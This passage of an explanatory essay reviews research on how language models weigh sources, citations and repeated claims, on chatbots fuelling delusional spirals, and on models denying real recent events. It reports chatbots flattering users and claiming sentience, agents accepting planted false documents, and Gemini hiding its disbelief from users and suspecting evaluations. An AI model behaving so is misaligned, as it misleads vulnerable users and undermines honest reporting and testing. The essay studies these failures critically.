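Here α depends only on the source, and η on how open the model is to that option on that question. A sentence that was persuasive when attributed to a dog was usually also persuasive when attributed to a professor. On average, the factor was about the same whether the model had first given the option a probability of 10% or 90%. Bayes' rule has the same form, with the likelihood ratio as the factor, so the models were combining the hint with their prior in roughly the right way, but with a factor of the wrong size. Nobody has tested whether the factor stays constant far below 10%, where extraordinary claims belong.

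The researchers then told the Qwen and Gemma models how accurate the source was. On a four-option question, 25% accuracy is chance, so the endorsement should not have changed the odds of the endorsed option. At 0%, it should have ruled the option out. In both cases the odds rose substantially. They also rose slightly when the source was openly malicious, and explicit warnings not to trust a quoted text reduced its effect but did not remove it. The models responded correctly to "the answer is not (X)", but did not treat an endorsement of X from a source that is always wrong as equivalent to that statement.

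### Governments, newspapers and a repeated post

A model's answer to an exam question can reflect both a source's influence and what the model already knows. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) separates the two by using invented people, buildings and events. A prompt contained two tables that disagreed on one detail, such as a person's profession, with both versions equally plausible. The researchers measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed when they attributed each table to an invented source.

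All 13 open models, from four developers, preferred a table with a source to one without. Eleven ranked government agencies and newspapers above named individuals and social media users, and governments came first in the combined ranking. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. A person's age, sex or academic title made little difference.

Repetition reversed the models' ranking of sources. When the researchers set a government agency's table against a social media user's table pasted into the prompt twice, every model switched to the social media version, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. Two identical tables from two different users produced a similar shift of 34 points. When the table appeared once with both users named above it, the shift was only 6 points and the models still preferred the government's version.

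The models responded to the number of copies and largely ignored how many people they came from, which is nearly the reverse of what Bayes' rule requires. A second copy of an answer from the same user has a likelihood ratio of 1, because he would be just as likely to repeat himself if he were wrong. A second user who reached the same answer independently adds evidence, however the page is laid out.

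Telling the models to judge credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original ranking. Schuster and colleagues had more success when they further trained the small model Gemma-3-4B to give the same probabilities with and without a repeated table, and added an instruction to consider credibility. In conflicts between a government and a social media user, the effect of repetition fell from 33 points to 7.

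Since each version started at even odds, the results apply only to ordinary disagreements. An agency's name might count for much less if its version were wildly improbable. The researchers say they did not test conflicts such as moon-landing conspiracies.

### Citations that cast doubt on true claims

Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, found that adding a citation to a false claim makes it more convincing to only some models. They took true and false claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine and attached either a real citation or a fabricated one, with an author, a venue and a year. Another language model judged whether each reply contained a hallucination, meaning a false statement presented as fact.

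Attaching a fabricated citation to a false claim raised the hallucination rate in Phi-4 Mini and two Gemma models, by up to 4.6 percentage points. It lowered the rate in Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini, by as much as 13.9 points in Llama. Those three models may have examined a claim more critically when it came with a citation.

The larger effect was on true claims, where a fabricated citation made all seven models worse:

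| Model | Hallucination rate on true claims with a fabricated citation | Increase over no citation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | 22.3 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 37.3% | 19.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7% | 10.2 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 40.6% | 3.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.1% | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3% | 3.2 |

Khurana and colleagues interpret these errors as denials of correct facts, which would make them cases of excessive disbelief. A fabricated citation should not count as evidence for a claim, but it is at most a weak reason to think the claim false. A model often accepts these same facts when they appear alone. Real citations also raised the rate on true claims in six of the seven models.

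This interpretation is weakened by the possibility that some of the "hallucinations" are mistakes about the citation rather than the claim, since the judge saw the citation's details and gave each reply a single yes-or-no label. Many of the pairings were also strange. Half of the citations came from a different field than the claim, and the "real" citations for general knowledge were borrowed from science, medicine and law. Hallucination rates were highest in general knowledge, reaching 78% for Llama with fabricated citations.

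The prestige of the cited venue made no consistent difference. Average rates across four tiers of fabricated citations differed by less than 4 points in every model and did not rise or fall steadily with prestige. A model that took the citations at face value should have given more weight to a leading journal than to an obscure one. The placement of the citation mattered more. Opening with "According to" was one of the two riskiest formats in five of the seven models.

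### The World Health Organization on 5G

None of those claims was extraordinary, but some in *Confident but Conflicted* (Qi and Lerman, 2026) come close. Four of its 12 health claims were clearly false, such as the claim that 5G signals break the hydrogen bonds in human DNA. Four others exaggerated a real effect, and the last four stated reasonable points too absolutely, for example that walking 10,000 steps a day instead of 7,500 brings no further benefit at all.

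Each of four models first rated its agreement with a claim on a seven-point scale. It then wrote a statement contradicting its own view, and the researchers presented that statement as coming from a new source. The sources had four levels of authority: an anonymous Reddit user, a dietitian, a professor of epidemiology and the WHO. The evidence also had four levels, from a pilot study of 24 people to a replicated trial of 8,200. Qi and Lerman summarized the effect as:

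trust elasticity = shift towards the new statement / (authority level × evidence level)

For the clearly false claims, average elasticity was between 0.02 and 0.26, and the researchers describe the models as immune. The division used to calculate elasticity makes that conclusion look stronger than it is. If the WHO cites the best trial and a model moves two points, the distance from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree", its elasticity is only 2/16, or 0.125. In the raw ratings, higher authority increased agreement with the false claims in all four models, and the WHO raised it by one to two points on average.

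If the WHO had really announced that 5G damages DNA, the models would be right to become somewhat more accepting of the claim. It is more likely, however, that somebody invented the announcement, and Hume's test favours the less improbable explanation. A seven-point scale is too coarse to show whether the models took this into account, but a shift to "somewhat disagree" suggests that they ended up giving the claim far more credence than an unverified sentence in a prompt could justify.

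The models tended to agree with the absolute claims at first, then moved further away from them as the source's authority rose. The source was arguing against the claims in those cases, so the models were moving towards its position. An appendix to the study describes this as a backfire, but the main text reports persuasion and no consistent backfire. The effects were larger for absolute claims than for exaggerated ones in three of the four models.

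### Research agents and one false document

A chatbot that can search the web can look for confirmation of a claim instead of relying on the name behind it. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether research agents do this. These are programs in which a language model plans a search, reads the results and writes a long report. For each of 100 research tasks, the researchers chose a false conclusion, generated documents supporting it and inserted them into the agents' search results without publishing them online. A report counted as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion.

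The main tests used two open agent programs, each running on three language models. Planting one document raised the share of reports that reached the false conclusion from zero to 54.7%. Planting more made little further difference, and the share peaked at 61.0% with three documents.

The researchers also varied the institution behind the documents and the style of the text. They ran the same comparison on Google's Gemini Deep Research:

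| Planted documents | Open agents | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| High-authority institution, paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium-authority institution, paper | 57.7% | 46% |
| Low-authority institution, paper | 46.2% | 8% |
| High-authority institution, blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| High-authority institution, news article | 44.0% | 34% |
| High-authority institution, social media post | 37.5% | 28% |

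In the open agents, rewriting a paper as a post reduced adoption by 23.5 points, while replacing a high-authority institution with a low-authority one reduced it by 14.8. Style therefore had the larger effect, even though it is easier to fake than an institution. Gemini responded much more to the institution and rarely adopted claims from low-authority ones.

Timing mattered more than either. Adoption was 40.5% when the agents saw the documents before starting their research, but 85.5% when they saw them just before writing the report. Agents that saw the documents early evidently had some chance to find contrary evidence in later searches. A document's position in the search results had almost no effect.

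Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with web search had all rejected as misleading. Three of those models also ran the agents, so an agent could build its report on a document that its own model had rejected when asked to check it. Telling one of the agent programs to verify its evidence lowered adoption from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model. Having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim instead lowered it to 20–58%. Using both methods lowered adoption most for two models but worked less well than either alone for the third, perhaps because the checking agent found the planted documents again and accepted them.

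Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found a similar gap with fabricated statistics. Models identified the fabrication in 76% to 100% of cases when they examined the methodology on its own. But when they had to combine several sources into one estimate, the models' estimates were similar whether the statistics were fabricated or valid.

The planted conclusions were false, but few were extraordinary. One was that trusts would become the fastest-growing part of China's financial industry. An agent has no strong prior against such a forecast, so these rates probably overstate how often it would accept a planted paper about a miracle.

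### Testimony about spirits

Some claims can't be checked, so a model can judge them only by their source. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, studied how far a source's good record on checkable claims carries over to such claims. Six models read about two men in a fictional village who forecast the river's level each week. One had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. Each man then endorsed explanations for local events, some natural and some spiritual. For example, a man might attribute a recurring summer fever either to the goat pens or to the spirits of the burial ground. The prompt never revealed the true cause.

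Guan measured how many points more credence a model gave a claim when the better forecaster endorsed it. A second version of the prompt cast the model as a lifelong villager in a world where people take spirits to exist:

| Model | River forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes | Natural causes, villager | Spiritual causes, villager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 25.0 | 4.6 |
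| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 | 26.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 25.9 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 | 14.8 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 4.4 |

In the first version, five models gave weight to the record when judging claims about natural causes, but hardly any when judging claims about spiritual ones. This may be partly because the models gave unendorsed spiritual claims a credence of 7% or less, and the same likelihood ratio moves a very low credence by fewer percentage points than a moderate one. The villager version tested this by raising the starting credences to between 26% and 63%. Qwen then treated the two kinds of claim about equally, which suggests that its low starting credence had caused the gap. A wide gap remained in Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5, so those models seem to have judged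 that skill with rivers doesn't make someone more reliable about spirits.

That judgement is sensible, because a track record is evidence only about questions that depend on the same skill, and nobody in the village had ever tested a forecast about ghosts. It is less obvious that the record should carry over to claims about goat pens, although someone who observes rivers well may also be good at observing fevers.

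In some prompts, the forecaster explained his success. When the better forecaster said he got his answers from a river spirit rather than a measuring post, his advantage on natural causes shrank by about 5 to 18 points in every model. This discount is defensible, because a man who credits spirits for his forecasts may also be wrong about what causes fevers. He gained almost nothing on spiritual causes. In the villager version, however, crediting the spirit instead of the post raised his advantage on spiritual causes from 3.0 to 14.4 points in Sonnet, which fits the assumption that spirits exist and talk to him. Qwen's figure rose by as much, but its figure for natural causes rose too, so the gain was not specific to spiritual causes. Llama's figure rose from −15.6 to 3.8, which only returned it to about where it was when he gave no explanation.

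Guan also tested meaningless statements, which deserve little belief whatever their source. People in 24 countries had rated vague New Age sentences as more credible from a physicist than from a spiritual leader, by 4.34 to 3.69 on a seven-point scale. The models mostly rated them as more credible from the spiritual leader. When Guan replaced the New Age words with terms such as "entropy" and "decoherence", most of the models switched to rating the physicist higher, though the sentences were just as meaningless. The models were matching the speaker to the vocabulary, but with only two sentences of each kind, the experiment can't show how general this pattern is.

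Guan also examined how confidence in a belief changes when an expert who shares it admits that how it works is "a mystery". People's confidence fell by 0.61 points for religious beliefs and 1.13 for scientific ones. In most cases, models playing those same people lost more confidence in the scientific beliefs than the people did, but their confidence in the religious beliefs hardly changed.

### Which cues track reliability

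A source's record of accuracy on similar questions is the best guide to its reliability, because it gives the likelihood ratio almost directly. An institution's reputation is a fair guide if the claim really came from that institution. Format and repetition are poor guides, since anyone can format a text as a paper or repeat it. Popularity is harder to classify, because a newspaper may attract many readers by being accurate or by being entertaining.

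Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, separated popularity from reliability using 132 real news sites, 22 for each combination of three levels of popularity and two levels of reliability. They measured reliability with a composite of published ratings. Thirteen models answered numerical questions, such as what Angola's ratio of teachers to pupils was in 1984. The researchers then told the models that one of the sites had given a certain figure, ranging from a third to three times the true value, and asked again.

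The size of a model's revision was almost uncorrelated with the site's reliability (0.03) or popularity (0.07), where 1 is a perfect correlation. When two sites made the same claim, a model revised its answer more for the reliable one 51% or 52% of the time. Larger and newer models were better at telling helpful figures from harmful ones, but no better at telling good sites from bad ones. The results were similar when the researchers told two of the models that a web search had confirmed the quotation.

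This is compatible with the strong effects of "expert" and "government", because those words indicate authority in the prompt itself, whereas the name of a news site helps only a model that knows the site and uses what it knows. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each site before revising, the ratings correlated at 0.41 with the published ones, so the models had a moderate idea of which sites were reliable. Their revisions then correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings and at 0.09 with the published ones. Asking for a rating first is an easy improvement, but it solves only a small part of the problem.

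Models can also respond to features that have nothing to do with reliability. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports results for sources described as Black or white, with a stated reliability of 80%. One model, Luna at its high setting, set the report aside and declined to judge in 46% of cases when the source was Black and 9% when the source was white. When it did use a report, it trusted Black sources slightly more, at 85% compared with 81%. A test that measured only how much the model's judgment changed when it used a report would therefore have missed the bias. With a revised prompt, the model still set aside 27% of Black sources and 3% of white ones.

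## Extraordinary claims in long conversations

Most tests of deference give a model one ordinary claim and record one answer, but some users spend weeks discussing a single extraordinary claim with a chatbot. In early 2025 Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed that he was living in a false universe and could escape only by unplugging his mind from it. Another user, Allan Brooks, came to believe that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) recounts both cases and notes that a support group, the Human Line Project, has documented almost 300 like them.

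Psychiatrists call a belief a delusion if it doesn't change despite conflicting evidence. According to *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026), the delusions people develop with chatbots tend to involve revelations or a messianic mission, the conviction that the AI is sentient, or a romance with it. Some of these people had earlier psychotic or mood disorders, and others had no psychiatric history.

The claims all have very low priors, but some are easier to test than others. A mathematician could check Brooks's discovery. *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* (CBS News, 2026) describes a ChatGPT user, Micky Small, who went to a beach at sunset for a date with someone who never came. It is much harder to say what Torres could have observed that would have been evidence against the claim that the universe was false.

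### How agreement can build up

Each time a user sends a message, a chatbot program normally gives the model the whole conversation so far, including the model's own replies, and the model writes what comes next. The text it continues therefore includes anything it has already agreed to.

*AI Psychosis* (2026) paraphrases a conversation in which a user tells GPT-5 about an imagined life that feels more real than the actual one. By the fourth turn, GPT-5 replies that the other world "feels very real". By the tenth, the user wants a full day of that life written down, almost as proof that it exists. By the seventeenth, GPT-5 calls the feeling "deeply, unmistakably real". Neither reply states outright that the other life exists, and both could pass as sympathy. But to raise doubts at turn 17, GPT-5 would have had to break with its earlier replies.

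The proposed mechanism is a feedback loop. The user states the claim, and the model gives a mildly agreeable reply. This makes another agreeable reply more probable on the next turn, because it fits the conversation better than a sudden objection. The user takes the agreement as support and restates the claim more confidently, and the loop repeats.

Repetition by the same user has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the model's own agreement adds no information, so neither is evidence for the claim. Under Bayes' rule, the model's credence should be the same after forty messages as after one, unless the user has supplied new information. If the model instead doubled the odds with each round of repetition and agreement, its credence would rise from one in a million to about 50% after twenty rounds.

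Experiments have shown that users' assertions sway models' replies and that some models become more agreeable as a conversation grows. The idea that a model's own earlier agreement causes this increase in agreeableness is still largely conjecture.

### The same statement fifty times

In the simplest version of the loop, the user only repeats himself. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind that Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues published in *Scientific Reports*. The researchers wrote 100 false statements, from "Cheese is green" to "Coffee stunts your growth", and sent each to seven models 50 times in a row in a single conversation. People who did not know which model had written a reply judged whether it affirmed the statement.

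ChatGPT 3.5 affirmed the false statements in 12.3% of its replies, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 3.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 0.08%, or four replies out of 5,000. The other four models stayed below 1.5%. ChatGPT 3.5 affirmed more of the statements as the conversations went on, from 3 of the 100 at the first prompt to 18 at the fiftieth. All seven models date from early 2025 or before.

ChatGPT 3.5 most often rejected a statement throughout the conversation. In other conversations it eventually agreed and then alternated, switched rapidly between agreeing and disagreeing from early on, or agreed throughout. The switching may come from sampling, since a model that gives agreement a middling probability will sometimes agree and sometimes not. It doesn't look like a credence that rises a little with every repetition. The steady rejections are compatible with the loop, because a model's early rejections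 also become part of the text it continues.

The judges in this study counted a reply as an affirmation if it endorsed the statement, or if it rejected the statement but introduced some other significant falsehood. In a second experiment, the researchers argued with the models using 33 increasingly forceful prompts, ending in insults. DeepSeek-R1 seemed the easiest to persuade, but *Study* (University of Arizona News, 2026) attributes this mostly to sarcastic answers that the researchers couldn't interpret reliably.

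The researchers also showed each model its own replies that had affirmed a falsehood, this time in a new conversation. Four models corrected all of their errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none, but it had only four to correct.

The low rates are reassuring because "cheese is green" is such an improbable claim. But besides repeating a claim, a user with a delusion adds details, answers objections and builds on what the chatbot has said. Models can also give in without repeated pressure. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a UNESCO and University College London report in which 15 models abandoned many correct answers about climate, usually at the first objection.

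### Nineteen people's chats

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The chats contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o. Nine people had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as ones about faster-than-light travel, and nine had discussed whether the AI was sentient. Four felt they had supernatural powers, and three felt watched.

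The researchers had a language model label every message for 28 kinds of behaviour. It found delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages and some form of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots'. The chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. One wrote, "This isn't standard AI behavior. This is emergence."

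Some of the patterns are what the loop would produce. After a user treated the chatbot as a person, it was 2.3 times more likely than usual to claim or imply sentience within the next three messages. If a chatbot is more likely to call itself conscious when the user already thinks it is, its claims are weak evidence, because it would probably make them even if it were not conscious. When the chatbot claimed sentience, the rest of the conversation also tended to be more than 50% longer. These are correlations, so the claims may have kept people talking, or the most absorbed users may have both talked longer and drawn out more such claims.

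The chats also show how affirming a claim differs from believing it. One participant began by writing fiction with a chatbot and ended up convinced that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. A model speaking as a character isn't endorsing what it says, but if the user stops treating the story as fiction, similar sentences can act as endorsements, whatever credence the model would report if asked.

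These percentages don't show how chatbots behave in general, because many participants came from a support group and the researchers left out chats without signs of delusion. The labels are also imperfect. In a check of 560 messages, the labelling model agreed with the majority of human readers 77.9% of the time, and agreement was hardly better than chance for the label recording whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities.

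### Right in isolation, wrong in conversation

A chatbot can endorse a delusional claim in conversation yet criticize it correctly when shown the claim on its own. Luthra (2026) found this in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them in Conversation*, which used simulated users to test several possible explanations for why chatbots endorse delusions, including that they can't tell the claims are absurd. Most of the tests were on Claude Haiku 5.5, with fewer on DeepSeek V4-Flash and a Qwen model.

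If a credence is a model's probability of assenting to a claim, a model that is far more likely to assent in the middle of a conversation than in response to a fresh prompt has two very different credences in the same claim. A test that asks about each claim only once, in isolation, would find only the more sensible credence. Neither answer is enough to establish what the model believes, so other kinds of test are needed.

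Luthra also tried three ways of correcting the models partway through the conversation: instructing them at the fourth turn to be honest, telling them that their engagement had made the user more confident, and having them assess their own conduct. All three produced explicit objections to the user's claims. But when the simulated user returned to the original claims, the models went back to affirming them within a few turns.

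In small tests on one model, neither stating that the user was a senior figure nor removing the emotional and existential content had a clear effect. The model examined the claims more critically when they came from an AI agent instead of a person. Luthra's best explanation is that the model follows its own earlier agreement, which a brief correction can't outweigh. Luthra did not test this explanation. A direct test would keep the user's messages and replace the model's agreeable replies with neutral ones. If the explanation is right, most of the drift should disappear.

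Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, came closer to such a test by replaying parts of the real chats to newer models with more or less of the earlier conversation attached. They used a regression to control for how often the earlier replies had already shown the same behaviour. Adding 100 messages still raised the share of replies with delusional content by about 4 percentage points, so imitation of earlier replies is probably not the whole explanation. Separate statistical modelling of the 19 participants' chats suggests that imitation does contribute, since the chatbots' own messages had a strong and lasting influence on what they wrote later.

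In a test of five models reported by 404 Media, the models that scored higher on safety became more cautious as the chats went on. According to Slashdot's version of the story, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were the safest, and Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro did worst. Growing caution is reasonable because one strange remark may be a joke or the start of a novel, but fifty of them are good reason to think the user is unwell.

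### Newer models in the same conversations

Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, observe that earlier safety research on mental health mostly tested general therapeutic quality or the response to a single message from someone in crisis. Several newer benchmarks test whole conversations, but nearly all of them use simulated users. DelusionEval uses 589 excerpts, usually about 20 messages long, from the real chats of 18 people. For each user message, the tested model receives the real conversation up to that point and writes one reply. Another model, GPT-5.1, then scores the reply for 16 kinds of behaviour. The reply is not added to the conversation, so the next test also uses only the original text.

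Four of the 16 behaviours make up the category of delusional content: endorsing an implausible belief, claiming sentience, claiming abilities the chatbot lacks, and talk of awakening or emergence. The results for some of the models were:

| Model | Replies with delusional content |
|---|---|
| Original chatbots (mostly GPT-4o) | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
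| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% |

The first figure is inflated because the researchers chose excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. GPT-4o's score when they ran it again is a fairer baseline, and GPT-5.4 produced less than a third as much delusional content as GPT-4o did in that rerun. Progress has not been steady, since GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo. Reasoning at length before replying lowered GPT-5.4's score by only 2.6 points, which may be due to chance.

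A model with a low score in this category can still be unsafe. When users talked about harming themselves or others, GPT-5.4 discouraged it in 63.2% of the scored replies and Qwen3.5-9B in 5.0%.

The design also limits what the scores mean, because each model had to continue a conversation that another chatbot had already steered into delusion. The scores measure whether a model can steer the conversation back out, and a model that does this badly might never have caused the delusion itself. Simulated users avoid that problem because the tested model's own replies shape the conversation, but these users may not react as a deluded person would. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that researchers usually test models through a programming interface and almost never through the apps that people use. It compares the two in 56 conversations of 20 turns each.

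### A user who follows Bayes' rule

Chandra and colleagues used a mathematical model of a perfectly rational user to test whether users spiral because they don't reason carefully enough to see through a chatbot's flattery.

The user is unsure whether a claim is true, for example that vaccines are dangerous, and starts at 50%. In fact the claim is false. In each round she voices an opinion, choosing at random in proportion to her current credence, so at 70% she asserts the claim seven times in ten. The chatbot then looks at two new findings. Each supports the claim with probability 3/5 if the claim is true and 2/5 if it is false. The chatbot reports one finding, and the user updates by Bayes' rule. A report in favour of the claim has a likelihood ratio of:

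(3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5

A report against it divides the odds by the same number. Twelve more reports in favour than against are enough to raise her confidence from 50% to 99%.

An impartial chatbot picks one of the two findings at random and reports it truthfully. Only 40% of its reports favour the false claim, and the user almost always ends up close to the truth. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, inventing a finding if necessary. If she voices the false claim first, the reply makes her more confident in it and more likely to voice it again. When the chatbot was sycophantic in every round, half of the simulated users reached 99% confidence in the false claim within 100 rounds. Even when it was sycophantic in only one round in ten, significantly more users reached that level than with an impartial chatbot.

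The chatbot in this model only agrees with the user's latest remark. It doesn't need a view about the claim, and it never tries to convince her of anything.

Preventing the chatbot from inventing findings helps but doesn't solve the problem. A sycophantic chatbot that reports only real findings can still support the false claim whenever at least one of the two findings favours it. The chance of that is 1 − (3/5)², or 64%, whereas an impartial report would favour the claim 40% of the time. The user doesn't know how the chatbot chose which finding to report.

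Warning the user also helps. Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is from its replies. She is misled much less often than an unwarned user, but a chatbot that flatters her in 10% to 50% of rounds still misleads her more often than an impartial one does. Above 50%, the flattery becomes easy to detect. She finds it harder to detect flattery that uses selected truths than flattery that uses inventions, so a truthful sycophant misleads a warned user more effectively. Torres and Brooks both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but continued to spiral.

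The result is less relevant to extraordinary claims because the user starts with 50% confidence in the false claim. Under the same rules, a user who starts at about 12% voices the false claim in only one round in eight at first. In most of the other rounds, the chatbot's flattery moves her towards the truth. Even if the chatbot is sycophantic in every round, fewer than one such user in a thousand would reach 99% confidence in the false claim. The model explains how a serious suspicion can become certainty, but not how someone comes to seriously suspect something wildly improbable.

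Real users may get that far by dwelling on an idea they do not yet believe. Suppose a user starts out giving a claim a one-in-a-million chance of being true, raises it in every message, and treats each flattering reply as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. She would be 99% confident after 46 replies. Many of the real conversations were longer than that.

### Remedies

Luthra's corrections worked only briefly, which suggests that a remedy has to be renewed throughout the conversation. *AI Psychosis* includes one such remedy. The researchers scored the user's messages for delusional language and added the latest message's score to the model's prompt. In one example, a simulated user suspected persecution. The model elaborated on the suspicion and implicitly validated it when it didn't have the score, but with the score it avoided endorsing the suspicion, offered a neutral clarification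 and suggested sources of support.

Another approach is to evaluate the claim outside the conversation. Most of the models that Rodriguez and colleagues tested corrected their errors in a new chat, and Luthra's models criticized the claims when given them alone. A worried user could therefore open a new conversation and ask about the claim neutrally. A developer could automate the check by having a second copy of the model judge the claim without the history. This may work less well for a claim that makes sense only in the context of a long private story. It also requires the user to want a second opinion or the developer to impose one.

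Either remedy could also lead a model to reject surprising claims that are true. Some people who say they are being watched really are, and amateurs occasionally make mathematical discoveries. Rodriguez and colleagues repeated only false statements, and DelusionEval draws only on chats in which users had become deluded. A model that contradicted every unusual claim could therefore score very well on both.

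## Disbelief in surprising events that happened

A chatbot that contradicts every unusual claim will sooner or later deny something true. The risk is greatest for events after its knowledge cutoff, because the model may be unable to tell a genuine report from an invented one when neither matches anything in its training data.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026 the United States attacked Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the technology magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. The Columbia Journalism Review article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) quotes the replies. ChatGPT's began, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, replied that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025" and that any sensational claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.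 The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

Perplexity's statement about late 2025 was true, but it was wrong to treat that statement as evidence about January and then to suggest that someone had misled the user.

Wired called such answers expected behaviour, since the version of ChatGPT it used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. CJR disagrees. Its research partner, the Tow Center, asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR blames inconsistent decisions about when to search. Searching costs money and takes time, and chatbot companies use automated systems to decide which questions need it.

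Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that the question had been flagged as "likely fraud", which CJR takes to mean that the service used less computation on it. If so, the event's improbability may have made the question look suspicious, which then led the service to do less of the checking that would have shown the news to be true.

Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after reading about the failure and thought OpenAI had already patched it, so his retest doesn't settle the cause. A training cutoff explains why a model has no information about an event, and a missed search explains why it didn't get any. Neither explains the tone of the replies, because a model without the information could still have answered "I don't know."

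### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Two months earlier, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had tried Google's Gemini 3 before its release and could not convince it that the year was 2025. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes his account. When he showed the model articles and images, it accused him of generating them with AI. It pointed out "dead giveaways" in real Wikipedia entries and tiny details in image search results that supposedly proved them fake. Karpathy then realized he had forgotten to turn on the search tool. Once he did, the model looked up the news and accepted that he was right. He thought he had probably been given an earlier version with an outdated system prompt, so the released model may have been easier to convince.

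The released model still had doubts, but it mostly kept them out of its answers. When Alice Blair, who writes a nonfiction newsletter about current AI, asked it to edit her work, she also read the summaries of its reasoning that Google displays. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025, which Gemini took to be in the future. It decided to treat the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario" and edit it for flow, clarity and internal consistency. It also doubted that GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August, was a real model, but none of this was apparent from the edits it returned.

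A test that scored only the final answers would have missed this disbelief. The disbelief could still easily affect those answers, since an editor who thinks a text is fiction has no reason to check its facts.

Blair also reports that Gemini often gave a probability above 99% that it was in a simulated environment. During a casual coding task, it gave a 10% to 65% chance that it was being evaluated. Another user said that Gemini doubted the date in a substantial fraction of his coding sessions and sometimes doubted the results of its own web searches.

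Blair guesses that Google trained the model too heavily on evaluations, which left it with too high a prior that any given situation is one. The habit may also have raised its test scores, which would have given Google little reason to remove it. It isn't absurd for a model to suspect an evaluation, because researchers do give models invented documents, as Zhu and colleagues did when they planted false papers in search results. But a model with hundreds of millions of users should expect most of its conversations to be real.

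### The odds of news after the cutoff

When a model denies an event because it has no record of it, the strength of that reason depends on when the event would have happened. The likelihood ratio of a missing record is:

P(no record | it happened) / P(no record | it did not happen)

If the United States had captured a foreign president in 2015, a recent model's training data would almost certainly mention it. Suppose the chance of finding no record, if it had happened, is one in 1,000. The likelihood ratio is then about 1/1,000, and the missing record nearly disproves the claim. For an event after the cutoff, the model would have no record whether or not it happened, so the ratio is 1 and the missing record should not change the odds. Events from the last months before the cutoff fall in between, because people are still writing about them when data collection stops.

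The time since the cutoff also matters. If an event has a constant probability h of happening in any month, the probability that it has happened within t months is:

1 − (1 − h)ᵗ

For a rare event, this is close to h × t. Suppose a well-informed observer in September 2024 would have put the chance of Maduro's capture at one in 5,000 per month. By January 2026, 16 months later, the chance that it had happened would be about one in 313. The effect is much larger for ordinary developments. If OpenAI had a 5% chance each month of releasing GPT-5, the chance that it had done so after 18 months would be 60%, and a newsletter that mentioned GPT-5 should hardly have been surprising.

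Now suppose that people ask a chatbot about Maduro's capture 100 times as often if it has happened as they would if it had not, when only jokers and believers of rumours would ask. Suppose also that a search then finds news reports with a combined likelihood ratio of 1,000. The table compares a model that ignores its missing record with one that treats it as if it concerned 2015:

| | Missing record ignored | Missing record treated as disproof |
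|---|---|---|
| Prior odds after 16 months | 1 to 312 | 1 to 312 |
| Likelihood ratio of the missing record | 1 | 1/1,000 |
| Credence after the user's question | 24% | 0.03% |
| Credence after the news reports | 99.7% | 24% |

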